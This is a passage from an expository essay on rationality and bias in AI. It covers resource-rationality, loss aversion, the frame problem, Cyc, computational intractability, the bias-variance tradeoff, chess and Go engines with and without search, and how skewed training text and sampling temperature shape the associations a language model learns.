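Here E is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and *u* measures how good the resulting judgement or decision is. The cost covers the time and attention that the procedure takes away from other decisions. The resource-rational procedure is the one in *H* with the highest *V*.

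Suppose there is a $10 prize for naming the ten-thousandth digit of π. A guess costs almost nothing and is right one time in ten, so it is worth about $1. Working out the digit by hand would secure the $10, but if the labour costs $1,000, the net result is a loss of $990, so a person with a pencil does better to guess. A computer can calculate the digit for less than a cent and gain more than $9.99, so it does better to calculate.

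By this standard, a shortcut can be reasonable for a person but unreasonable for an AI that copies it without having the human limits that make it worthwhile. The idea also has roots in AI research, where a program is called "bounded-optimal" if no other program would do better on the same hardware.

Lieder and Griffiths offer their formula as a method for building models of the mind, and explicitly not as a new standard for judging people. They think it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. Ortega and colleagues note that for any behaviour somebody can construct a goal that makes it optimal, and the same is true of costs. An analyst who invents a cost to explain every apparent mistake will therefore never conclude that people are irrational. When costs are measured independently, however, people can fall short of resource-rationality. Holmes and Cohen compared people with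 the best possible trade-off between speed and accuracy in simple perceptual decisions, such as which way most dots on a screen are moving. People gathered too much evidence before they decided, although psychologists more often accuse them of deciding too quickly.

One can accept both bounded rationality and the stricter standards, because a standard for judging answers need not be a method for producing them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Peano's axioms define what counts as a correct sum for children and adults alike, but they are not a guide to teaching children to add.

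### Three meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" has three meanings in discussions of AI, and only one of them always implies a fault in reasoning.

*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. Every learner needs it. In the earlier task of predicting whether an animal can fly from three yes-or-no facts (feathers, wings and swimming), there are eight possible combinations. If a learner has seen seven of them and knows the right answer for each, exactly two rules covering all eight fit what it has seen. Those rules give opposite answers for the eighth combination, so a learner with no preference between them can only guess.

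The problem gets far worse with more facts. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow over a million combinations, and no realistic set of examples covers more than a fraction of them. Scientists face the same difficulty. Lieder and Griffiths write that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behaviour, so researchers who study the mind need strong inductive biases too. Having an inductive bias is not a defect, though some biases suit the world better than others.

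A *cognitive bias* is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard of rationality. The errors are systematic if they lean in one direction, like those of a scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy. The standard must be stated because a judgement can depart from one standard and satisfy another.

Loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, shows how unsettled the label "bias" can be. Psychologists measure it with λ, the ratio of the loss's weight to the gain's. A coin toss that wins $6 or loses $5 gains 50 cents on average. A person with a λ of 1.96 refuses the toss because losing $5 weighs as much as gaining $9.80, while a person with a λ of 1.07 accepts it because the loss weighs only as much as gaining $5.35.

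*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) cites two estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient λ. Brown and colleagues found an average of 1.96 across 150 studies, and Walasek and colleagues found 1.31 across 17. When Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed Brown's data, they got only 1.07 for gambles with gains and losses of equal size and no fixed order, which is not significantly different from no loss aversion. Their reanalysis doesn't settle the dispute, because Yechiam is a party to it.

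Even if people do weigh losses more heavily than gains, doing so may not always be a mistake. Yechiam and Tarabeih explain that researchers call this a bias because, objectively, losing a sum should matter as much as gaining it, especially when the sum is small. But a tenant who needs her last $500 for rent has good reason not to stake it on an even bet, and an AI that turned down the bet on her behalf would be serving her well.

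A *social bias* is a systematic difference in how a system describes or treats groups of people. It can occur without a cognitive bias. An insurer that charges young drivers more treats age groups differently, but its statistics may be accurate. A cognitive bias can also occur where no social group is involved, as when people expect a small hospital's records to vary no more than a large one's. Evidence of one kind of bias is therefore not necessarily evidence of the other. The two overlap when a stereotype is stronger than the evidence for it. Yechiam and Tarabeih list findings of both kinds for language models, including favouritism towards an in-group and estimates that shift with irrelevant information.

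### When an association is irrational

Most useful knowledge includes associations, so a judgement is not irrational merely because it rests on one. There is no agreed test for when such a judgement is irrational, but the four standards suggest one. Relying on an association is irrational if the cue carries no information about the case at hand, or if the system has other information that should reduce the cue's weight and doesn't use it. In either case, the system must also be able to reach the better judgement with reasonable effort. The test is easy to apply to a superstition but harder to apply in some other cases.

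Applying an accurate stereotype to an individual is not irrational in itself. The people who read Tversky and Kahneman's sketches of engineers and lawyers erred by ignoring how many of each the group contained, so using a group's rate cannot always be a mistake. If 70% of one group and 50% of another can do a certain job, then 70% and 50% are the correct estimates for two applicants about whom nothing else is known. Now both applicants pass a test that, in either group, capable people pass nine times as often as others do. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by nine in each case, which gives about 95% for the first applicant and 90% for the second. The gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to about 5, so a system that still kept them 20 points apart would be reasoning badly.

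An employer who used the remaining 5 points would treat two people with identical test results differently because of their groups. Even if the prediction is accurate, that may be unjust or illegal, and better reasoning about probabilities won't settle whether it is.

A faithful summary of an unrepresentative sample is harder to classify. A learner that knows about aeroplanes only from newspapers, which report crashes and seldom mention safe landings, may conclude that flying is very dangerous. By the standard of correspondence, it is badly wrong. But if it cannot know how newspapers choose their stories, it has used its evidence reasonably, and the error comes from the sample. If it does know and still doesn't correct for the selection, its reasoning is at fault. It would be harder to blame the sample if a language model made the same error, because its training text probably includes plenty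 of discussion of what newspapers leave out.

Yechiam and Tarabeih tested whether language models consider how much evidence supports a report. They told OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 about a fictitious experiment in which people had either avoided losses or chased gains, then offered them the same gambles. The experiment was described as either "very small", with 43 people, or "very large", with 10,583. The models' choices shifted toward the reported behavior almost equally in both cases, even though the larger sample would give a much more precise result. If 60% of people accepted a gamble, the typical sampling error would be about 7 percentage points with 43 people and half a point with 10,583.

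This looks like neglect of sample size, but the design leaves some doubt. The best guess about what most people prefer may be the same after either report, because a smaller sample should mainly reduce confidence in the guess. Whether a model accepts or rejects a gamble shows little about that confidence. The two models are also well behind current ones.

The clearest failure of rationality is letting an irrelevant number change an estimate. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of their subjects and then asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10, and 45 among those who saw 65. The wheel carried no information about Africa, so ignoring it would not have made the estimates less accurate.

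A defender of bounded rationality could reply that the formula is for judging procedures, not single answers. Outside the laboratory, the number people anchor on is often informative, like the asking price of a house, so anchoring might be a habit worth having even though it causes errors when the number comes from a wheel. This is a fair defence of the habit, but the subjects' estimates were still biased. An AI that could easily check whether a number was relevant would have less need to anchor.

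The last case is a rule of thumb that works well but contradicts itself. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* describes a buyer choosing among three cars. The buyer compares any two by price, or by safety rating if their prices differ by less than $1,000.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating (stars) | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

A and B are close in price, so the buyer chooses A because it is safer. B and C are also close in price, so the buyer chooses B over C for the same reason. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so the buyer chooses C over A, which makes the preferences circular. This incoherent rule still usually leads to better choices than always taking the cheapest car, which would avoid the circle but would also mean giving up three stars of safety to save ten dollars.

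The same thing can happen with predictions. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person might go through clues in order of reliability, such as whether each has an airport, and stop at the first clue that favors one city. Waiting until one city is two clues ahead guards against a single misleading clue, but with three cities it can also make the person's judgements of size run in a circle, putting A above B, B above C and C above A. The paper argues that waiting for a two-clue lead is probably more accurate, but it does not measure by how much.

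*Accuracy and Coherence*, a shorter piece on the website of the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, concludes that incoherent answers do not by themselves show irrationality, because avoiding them might have meant giving up too much accuracy. The same applies to machines, but only when no better procedure is practical. In the case of the three cars, a better procedure is practical. If each star is worth $500, the buyer can subtract $500 per star from the price and take the lowest result. That gives $17,000 for A, $17,350 for B and $17,300 for C, which ranks A first, C second and B last, with no circle. A computer can easily do this for every car on the market. The calculation does not provide the $500 figure or a reason to think that only price and safety matter.

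## Whether learned association beats explicit logic on open-ended problems

Some problems come with a complete list of what matters. The car buyer had only price and safety to compare, and in chess the rules fit on a page and the whole position is on the board. Most of what people want from an advanced AI, such as tidying a kitchen or advising a patient, has no such list. According to the premise, learned association may work better than deterministic logic on these problems.

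The case that learned association beats explicit logic on open-ended problems has two parts. The first is that nobody has managed to write down the rules for everyday life, and a complete set might take too long to apply. The second is that a learner can pick up regularities from examples even when nobody can state them. The two parts need separate evidence, because even if explicit logic fails, association might fail too.

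### The frame problem

Early AI researchers who wanted a robot to reason by logic had trouble with simple actions. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the difficulty, known as the frame problem, in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules. After a robot paints an object a certain colour, the object has that colour. After it moves an object to a certain place, the object is in that place.

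Suppose a red box is in the house, and a robot paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. A person would conclude that the box in the garden is blue. Suppose a logical system has only two rules, that painting a box changes its colour and that moving a box changes its location. It can conclude only that the box is in the garden, because nothing in the rules excludes the possibility that moving a box also changes its colour.

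The obvious repair is to add *frame axioms*, which state which properties each action leaves unchanged. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so *M* actions and *N* properties require nearly *M* × *N* axioms. A household robot with 200 actions and 5,000 properties to track would need almost a million.

A much shorter alternative is a default rule that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. The rule has exceptions that nobody can list in advance, such as moving the box into a pot of paint. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore developed *non-monotonic* logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. These logics had their own difficulties, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now considers the technical problem "more-or-less solved", so the frame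 problem in this narrow form is no longer a good argument against logic.

Philosophers found a wider problem behind it. When a robot that stores its beliefs as sentences takes a teacup out of a cupboard, it must update its belief about where the cup is, but not its beliefs about where the teapot is or how warm the room is. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot with as many beliefs as a person cannot check them all after every movement, and one that checks only the objects directly involved in its task will lose track of the spoon.

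Telling the robot to consider only what is relevant doesn't help much, because relevance depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to know that it can now fill the cup, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to know that the shelf where the cup stood is now clear. A programmer could write rules for recognising each situation, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that the robot would then need more rules to decide which features of the situation to use, and so on without end. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that in principle anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant to anything else. Fast retrieval doesn't solve the problem either. A search engine can find every web page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only if someone thinks to search for both.

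Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, pointed out that people also fail to foresee the consequences of their actions, so a robot need not be perfect. Fodor answered that this excuses the robot's mistakes without explaining how it should decide what to ignore. Learned association offers at least a partial answer. A network trained on many descriptions of kitchens may come to connect cups with spoons without anyone writing a rule for when spoons are relevant.

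Some philosophers argue that the problem arises for neural networks too, and language models do make mistakes of this kind. *ProRAC* (2025) tests a method in which a language model works through a series of actions and updates its description of the situation after each one. The paper reviews wrong answers from this method and simpler ones, and finds several types that match classical problems of logical AI. Some errors concerned what an action leaves unchanged, which is the frame problem. Others concerned indirect effects, like the movement of the spoon (the *ramification problem*), or the conditions an action requires (the *qualification problem*). For example, a rowboat will get someone across a river only if it has oars, the oars are sound, the hull doesn't leak, and so on indefinitely. The strongest model tested was DeepSeek-V3, and newer models are much more capable, so these errors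 may have become less frequent. Still, they show that a system can learn without a written list of rules and not reliably know what the list would have contained.

### Cyc

In 1984, Douglas Lenat began Cyc, the most determined attempt to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer as statements in formal logic. His staff wrote down facts that encyclopaedias leave out because every reader knows them, for instance that a person cannot be in two places at once. Over four decades, the collection grew to tens of millions of rules and assertions.

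Cyc had a problem with speed as well as completeness. Its general theorem prover was far too slow at working through so many statements, so Lenat's team added over a thousand specialised reasoning modules, each quick at one kind of inference, and used the general prover only as a last resort.

Cyc found some commercial uses but never acquired the broad common sense that Lenat had hoped for. Language models can discuss almost any everyday situation without having been given a list of common-sense rules. This is probably the best historical evidence that learned association beats explicit logic on open-ended problems, but the comparison is uneven. A few hundred people at most wrote Cyc's rules, whereas language models learn from the writing of many millions and use vastly more computing power. Cyc, like MYCIN, also has the advantage that an engineer can trace a wrong conclusion to the statements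 behind it.

### Correct reasoning that takes too long

Even a complete list of rules and probabilities might be impossible to use. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact reasoning with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities, is *NP-hard*. Roughly, a method that solved every case quickly could also be used to quickly solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a quick method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

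The proof, as Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains, depends on hiding a logical puzzle inside a network. Take three yes-or-no facts, and ask whether they can satisfy all of these conditions at once:

- It is raining or snowing.
- It is not raining, or it is windy.
- It is not snowing, or it is not windy.

We can turn the puzzle into a Bayesian network by giving each fact a 50% probability, adding a node for each condition that is true exactly when the condition holds, and adding a final node that is true only if all the conditions hold. Two of the eight combinations of facts satisfy all the conditions (rain and wind without snow, and snow without rain or wind), so the final node has a 25% probability of being true. If the puzzle had no solution, that probability would be zero, so anyone who can calculate it can tell whether the puzzle has a solution.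 Checking eight combinations is easy, but 300 facts have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that guaranteeing even a rough approximation of the answer is NP-hard in general. They also found a fast random-sampling method that works when none of the probabilities in the network is too extreme. Huggins concludes that determinism causes the difficulty. The hard networks are those in which some nodes behave almost like logical rules, as in the weather puzzle.

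Rational choice has a similar limit. Suppose an investor must choose between two versions of each of 40 assets. If she cares only about her average total income, she can pick the better version of each asset separately, which takes 40 comparisons. If she also dislikes risk, her choices affect one another, because two investments that fail together are worse than two that fail at different times. She then has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations to consider.

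Clever methods can often avoid checking every combination, but Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, proved that they cannot always do so quickly, assuming that the usual conjecture about NP-hard problems is true. His theorem covers choosers who, like this investor, treat a dollar from one source the same as a dollar from another. Such a chooser can maximise expected utility in reasonable time only if the utility function *u* is a sum of separate parts:

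*u*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*) = *f*(*x*₁) + … + *f*(*xₙ*)

Here *x*₁ to *xₙ* are the incomes from the *n* assets. An investor with this kind of utility function considers each decision separately, a habit called narrow choice bracketing that psychologists have often observed in people. Without the assumption that the sources are interchangeable, a little more foresight is feasible. In Camara's example, a consumer works out how much sunscreen and how many winter coats she would buy in each possible place before deciding where to live.

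His most surprising result is that, for many goals that do not split up so neatly, a chooser with limited time cannot both guarantee some fixed share of the best possible outcome and choose as if maximising the expected value of any utility function. Some shortcuts guarantee at least half of the best outcome, but the choices they produce violate the axioms of expected utility. An agent with limited time may therefore serve its goals better by choosing in a way that looks irrational from outside. Unlike the car buyer, who had a practical way to avoid circular preferences, this agent would need too much time to follow the better procedure.

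These theorems concern the hardest cases, which may be rare. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara considers a program that needs a minute for 99% of problems and a year for the rest. A sensible person would stop it after a minute and accept a second-best choice in the remaining cases. Camara agrees that this may be reasonable, but notes that the standard definition of rationality requires the best choice every time. The theorems therefore rule out perfect rationality with limited computing time, but not reasoning that is excellent nearly always.

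Intractability also gives no special advantage to learned association. A neural network runs on the same kind of computer as a theorem prover, so it cannot solve NP-hard problems quickly and reliably either. It answers in a fixed time by giving up any guarantee that the answer is right. Sampling methods and Camara's shortcuts also give something up, but they are explicit procedures that a programmer can write. Intractability is a reason to accept approximations, but whether a learned approximation is better than a written one has to be tested case by case.

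### Why a cruder rule can predict better

The most complete model may predict badly even when a computer has plenty of time to run it. Statisticians explain this with a formula for the average squared error of a prediction method:

Expected error = bias² + variance + noise

*Bias* in this formula is the difference between the true value and the method's average prediction across all the samples it might have learned from. *Variance* measures how much the predictions change from one sample to another. *Noise* is the variation that no method could predict. Allowing some bias can often reduce a method's variance, so this statistical kind of bias is not necessarily a fault.

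Suppose that flats in one district rent for $1,100 a month on average, with a standard deviation of $300, while the city average is $1,000. One method predicts the rent of the next flat in the district by averaging the rents of four local flats. It has no bias, but its variance is 300²/4 = 22,500. Another method always predicts the city average, which is known almost exactly, so its variance is close to zero, but its bias is $100, or 10,000 when squared. Noise adds 90,000 to both, so the expected squared error is 112,500 for the local method and about 100,000 for the city-wide one. The two methods would be equally accurate with nine local flats. With 100, the local method's variance would fall to 900, and it would be clearly more accurate.

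Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton used this formula in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) to explain why simple rules often predict well. In one demonstration, they fitted curves of increasing complexity to 30-day samples of London's temperatures in 2000. More complex curves fitted the sampled days better, but a fairly simple curve best predicted the whole year, because the complex ones had fitted random variation in the sample. They also tested a rule that compares two cities by the first clue that favours one. The rule has a large bias because it ignores every later clue, yet it predicted better than several methods that used all the clues, especially when there were few examples to learn from.

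The one-clue method is an explicit rule that anyone can follow with a pencil, so this finding doesn't favour intuition over logic, though people sometimes cite it that way. A network with billions of weights is far more complex, and its variance may be severe when it has few examples. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in networks trained to judge chess moves. With positions from only 10,000 games, the larger networks overfitted, learning accidents of the training games. This problem disappeared with 100,000 games or more, and larger networks then did better. The formula therefore favours learned association when examples are plentiful and simple rules when they are scarce.

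### Chess and Go with and without search

Chess and Go are less open-ended than a kitchen because their rules are complete. But nobody can write a complete account of what makes a position good, and researchers can measure how different ways of judging positions affect playing strength. The standard measure is the Elo rating. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%, counting draws as half a win.

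Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied almost entirely on calculation. It examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second and judged them by about 8,000 features that its engineers had largely designed by hand. The same approach failed in Go, which offers roughly 250 moves at a typical turn, compared with 35 in chess. Expert Go players also found it hard to explain how they judged a position, so programmers had few rules to code.

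DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned this judgement by playing against itself. Its network takes in a position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A search program then explores those moves several turns ahead, using the network to judge the resulting positions. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) reports a rating of 5,185 for the complete program and 3,055 for the network alone, choosing moves without looking ahead. The network alone was weaker than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol a year earlier, which also used search and was rated 3,739. Learning made strong play possible, but more than 2,000 points of the final rating depended on explicit search.

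Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a neural network could play chess without search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They then trained transformers to predict these estimates. During play, the network scores each legal move once, and the program plays the move with the highest score.

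The largest network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. It could not have done this by memorising positions, because almost every game soon reaches one that has never occurred before. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, nearly as many as DeepMind's self-taught chess program AlphaZero solved using search. Its rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2,299. This may be because people resign lost games that programs would play on, and because programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

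The ratings below come from a separate tournament between programs, so they are not comparable with the rating against people or with the Go ratings. They cover programs from 2024 and earlier. The versions of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (an open program of similar design) without search choose moves by the network's estimate of the chance of winning.

| Program | Without search | With search |
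|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | 2,299 | not tested |
| Stockfish 16 (1.5 seconds per position) | not tested | 2,935 |

Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading much into comparisons between different programs, because the programs were trained differently and received different information. Comparing the same program with and without search is safer. Search added 478 Elo points to AlphaZero and 440 to Leela. With either gain, the version with search would be expected to score over 90% against the version without it.

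The network without search also sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. In an overwhelmingly strong position, many moves scored close to 100%, so it could keep switching between winning plans and even end up with a draw. The researchers added a written rule to prevent this. When the five best moves all scored above 99%, the program checked them with Stockfish and, if Stockfish also scored them all above 99%, played the one Stockfish ranked highest.

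These results support the idea that association can capture judgements nobody knows how to write down, but not that it makes explicit procedures unnecessary. The chess network learned from estimates that another program had produced by search, so much of its skill came from that search. Stockfish, in turn, uses a small neural network to judge positions. The strongest programs in both games combined learned judgement with explicit search, and developers now do something similar in mathematics by pairing language models with proof checkers.

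### Systematic thought

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised the best-known objection to association as a basis for thought in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Human thought is *systematic*, in that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Symbolic processing explains this because it represents "loves" as a relation with two places, and any name can go into either. A network of associations might learn to handle one sentence and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be built to carry out symbolic rules, but they argued that the rules would then explain the thinking and the network would only be the hardware.

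Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni replied with an experiment in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network* (2023). They taught people a tiny artificial language in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations on them. If "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles. After a few examples, people interpreted new combinations correctly about 80% of the time. Lake and Baroni then trained a standard transformer on many such languages, changing the words' meanings each time so that memorising them was useless. The network did about as well as people on new combinations.

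A network can therefore learn to be systematic without a built-in symbolic system. But Lake and Baroni generated the practice tasks from explicit grammars designed to reward systematic answers, and the skill did not extend to combinations much longer or more complex than those in training. Fodor and Pylyshyn's question about why thought *has* to be systematic also remains open, because the same transformer would not have been systematic with different training.

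Some later critics went further and claimed that neural networks can never generalise properly. In *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Walid Saba compared two imaginary robots working out 3 × (5 + 2). One has explicit procedures for addition and multiplication, so it can evaluate any expression. The other has learned from examples and, in Saba's description, looks up the most similar one in its memory. He concluded that the second robot will always fail on problems unlike its training data, however much it is trained. As evidence, he described a sliding-tile puzzle that OpenAI's models of the time could not solve.

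Saba was right that explicit arithmetic is guaranteed to be correct in a way that learned arithmetic usually isn't, but he was wrong to describe networks in general as look-up tables. The chess network played well in positions that were not in its training data, and Quirke and colleagues had trained a transformer to add in a way they could verify completely. His puzzle was also a test of only two models, in about 2024.

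ARC-AGI-3, a test published by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, comes closer to measuring performance on unfamiliar problems. It puts a system in small games without instructions, so the system must work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games.

A high score by a neural network would be hard to reconcile with the claim that learned systems always fail outside their training data, but it wouldn't show whether the network found the rules by association or by something more like explicit reasoning. Interpreting the score would also require knowing the set-up, because a written program around the network could account for part of the result. These games still have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike a kitchen.

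A high average score can also hide serious gaps. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. It found a simple, unusual strategy that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could easily beat the program that used it. A strong amateur then learned the strategy and used it to beat superhuman programs himself. KataGo searched ahead in these games, but it relied on a network that evaluated the resulting positions incorrectly, so looking further ahead did not reveal the danger in time.

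## How skewed training data become associations in a model

KataGo's weakness came from games it played against itself. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so some of their weaknesses may come from those people.

### Why good prediction includes human error

The *cross-entropy* is the average of the pretraining loss, −log *p*, over many occurrences of the same phrase:

*L* = −Σ *q*(*x*) log *p*(*x*)

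Here *q*(*x*) is the share of occurrences in which the token *x* comes next, and *p*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to *x*.

Suppose that "he" follows a certain phrase about a surgeon 80% of the time and "she" follows it 20% of the time. If the model gives "he" a probability of *p* and "she" the rest, its average loss is

*L* = −0.8 log *p* − 0.2 log(1 − *p*)

The slope of this curve, −0.8/*p* + 0.2/(1 − *p*), is zero when *p* = 0.8, where the loss is about 0.50. A model that gave the two words equal probability would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave "he" a probability of 99% would have a loss of 0.93. With any number of possible words, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. This is because cross-entropy equals a fixed amount that depends only on the text, plus Σ *q*(*x*) log(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)), where *q*(*x*) is the frequency of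 word *x* in the text and *p*(*x*) is the probability the model gives it. The sum is zero when the two are equal for every word and positive otherwise.

A model lowers its loss by matching its training text, even when the text is false. Suppose 70 out of 100 passages containing the words "people use only" continue with the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. If a model gives the myth a probability of 5% after those words because the myth is false, its loss will be higher than that of a model that gives it 70%.

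How likely a model is to predict the myth depends on the rest of the passage. The myth is more likely to appear on a motivational poster than in a neurology textbook, and very likely to appear in an article debunking it. To predict all these texts well, a model has to learn both what is true and who gets it wrong, so a model that predicts an error may still have learned the correct fact.

Almost every long passage is unique, so a model cannot predict the next word just by counting what followed the same passage before. It has to generalise from passages it treats as similar, and this spreads associations to new contexts. If most sentences about surgeons continue with "he", the model may favour "he" for a surgeon on a spaceship, even if nobody has written about one. It learns to link "surgeon" with "he" in the same way as it learns to link "salt" with "pepper". The review *AI biases as asymmetries*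 points out that language models could not work without such lopsided patterns, because what they learn about words is a record of which words occur together.

### How a program can exaggerate a skew

A model outputs a probability for each possible next word, and a program then chooses one. Many programs use a setting called *temperature* (*T*), which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, turning 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.64 and 0.04, which rescale to about 0.94 and 0.06.

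| How the program chooses | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | 80% | 20% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 94% | 6% |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% | 0% |

Always choosing the most likely word is reasonable for some purposes, such as guessing a real surgeon's pronoun without any other information. If 80% of surgeons are men, both in reality and in the training text, always guessing "he" would be right 80% of the time, while plain sampling would be right only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). But with the same method, a program writing a thousand stories about surgeons would make every surgeon a man. A model's output can therefore be much more skewed than its training text even when its probabilities match the text exactly.

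*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that image-recognition models trained on images with a gender skew amplified that skew. A classifier that always outputs the most likely label would have this effect, though there may be other causes.

The 80/20 split describes a model straight after pretraining. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to earn high scores rather than to match the frequencies in its training data, so it can move the split in either direction. If human raters slightly prefer stories with female surgeons, this training may push the share of "she" well above 20%.

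### Skews in the world, in the record and among writers

An 80/20 split in a text can come from several sources, and the loss is the same whichever it is.

Skew in the training data may reflect a skew in the world. If 80% of surgeons in some country are men and people write about each surgeon equally often, the text is accurate, and so is a model that learns from it. Using that figure to choose a pronoun for a particular surgeon may still be unwise or unfair.

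Another skew comes from what people choose to write down. Newspapers, for example, report plane crashes but not safe landings. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) chose to study age because they could check a stereotype about it against an objective figure. The US Census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, but online media showed women as younger than men across occupations.

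The researchers then had ChatGPT write about 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations, using typically male and female names. According to Nature Asia's summary, ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average. When it rated the CVs, it scored older men above the women. The resemblance between the media and ChatGPT's output suggests that the model learned the skew from text, but doesn't prove it, because later training could have contributed. The 1.6-year gap is small, but an employer who used such a system to rank applicants would apply the same skew to all of them.

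Images may be more biased than text. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Online images amplify gender bias* that the growing use of images online makes gender bias significantly worse. This matters for newer models, many of which learn from images as well as text.

The skew may also come from who writes the text or whom it quotes. *AI biases as asymmetries* notes that text from the web over-represents certain languages, cultures and perspectives. Similarly, *The Gender Gap Tracker* found that women made up less than 30% of the people quoted by seven English-language Canadian news sites between October 2018 and September 2020. Part of this gap may arise because reporters often quote ministers and chief executives, who are more often men. Whatever the reason, a model trained on these articles would learn mostly from men's opinions.

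Each kind of skew needs a different correction. A developer can add text by people who rarely appear in the data, and can check a stereotype about age against a census. But if the data describe the world correctly, changing them would make the model less accurate.

### Measuring associations in word vectors

The first widely used tests of such associations in machines adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use on people. A participant sorts words into four categories using two keys, each of which serves two categories. Someone who sorts "tulip" faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than with unpleasant words probably associates flowers with pleasantness. Many people who profess egalitarian views associate social groups with bad qualities on this test.

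Psychologists disagree about what the test measures. The traditional interpretation is that it reveals attitudes people are unwilling or unable to express. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes a newer view, that the test reflects statistical regularities people absorb from their surroundings, including pairings they don't endorse. If this view is right, a machine that only counts which words occur together should show the same associations.

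Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, tested this on word embeddings, which assign each word a list of numbers. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines* explains that these numbers place each word at a point in a 300-dimensional space, with similar words close together. Their method, the Word Embedding Association Test, uses two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The association of a single word *w* is

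*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = (average of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A*) − (average of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*)

The cosine is 1 when two words' vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The test score is

*S* = Σ *s*(*x*, *A*, *B*) over *X* − Σ *s*(*y*, *A*, *B*) over *Y*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "rose" has an average cosine of 0.40 with the pleasant words and 0.15 with the unpleasant ones, so its association is 0.25. If the associations of "tulip", "wasp" and "flea" are 0.20, −0.20 and −0.25, the score is the flowers' total minus the insects' total, or 0.45 − (−0.45) = 0.90. To check whether a score could be due to chance, a researcher can shuffle the target words between the two sets many times and count how often the score is at least as high.

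*Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) lists ten tests of this kind in the original set. Caliskan and colleagues applied the method to GloVe, a purely statistical system trained on web text, and replicated a range of results from human subjects. Some of the associations were morally neutral, such as those about flowers and insects, some concerned race or gender, and some matched facts, such as the actual distribution of men and women among careers.

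This showed that ordinary text contains enough information to produce human-like associations in a system without feelings or social experience, but not that text always will. The draft's title said that language corpora "necessarily" contain human biases, but the version published in *Science* in 2017 dropped the word. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) also objects that the score mixes implicit associations with opinions that writers stated openly. The distance between two vectors also doesn't show what a system will do with it.

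### Models that pass explicit tests

After pretraining, developers train chatbots to avoid bigoted statements, and this works well on direct tests. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 questions about people from different groups without giving it enough information to answer. In 98% of cases, it correctly replied that it did not have enough information. GPT-4 also showed little or no bias on two other standard tests.

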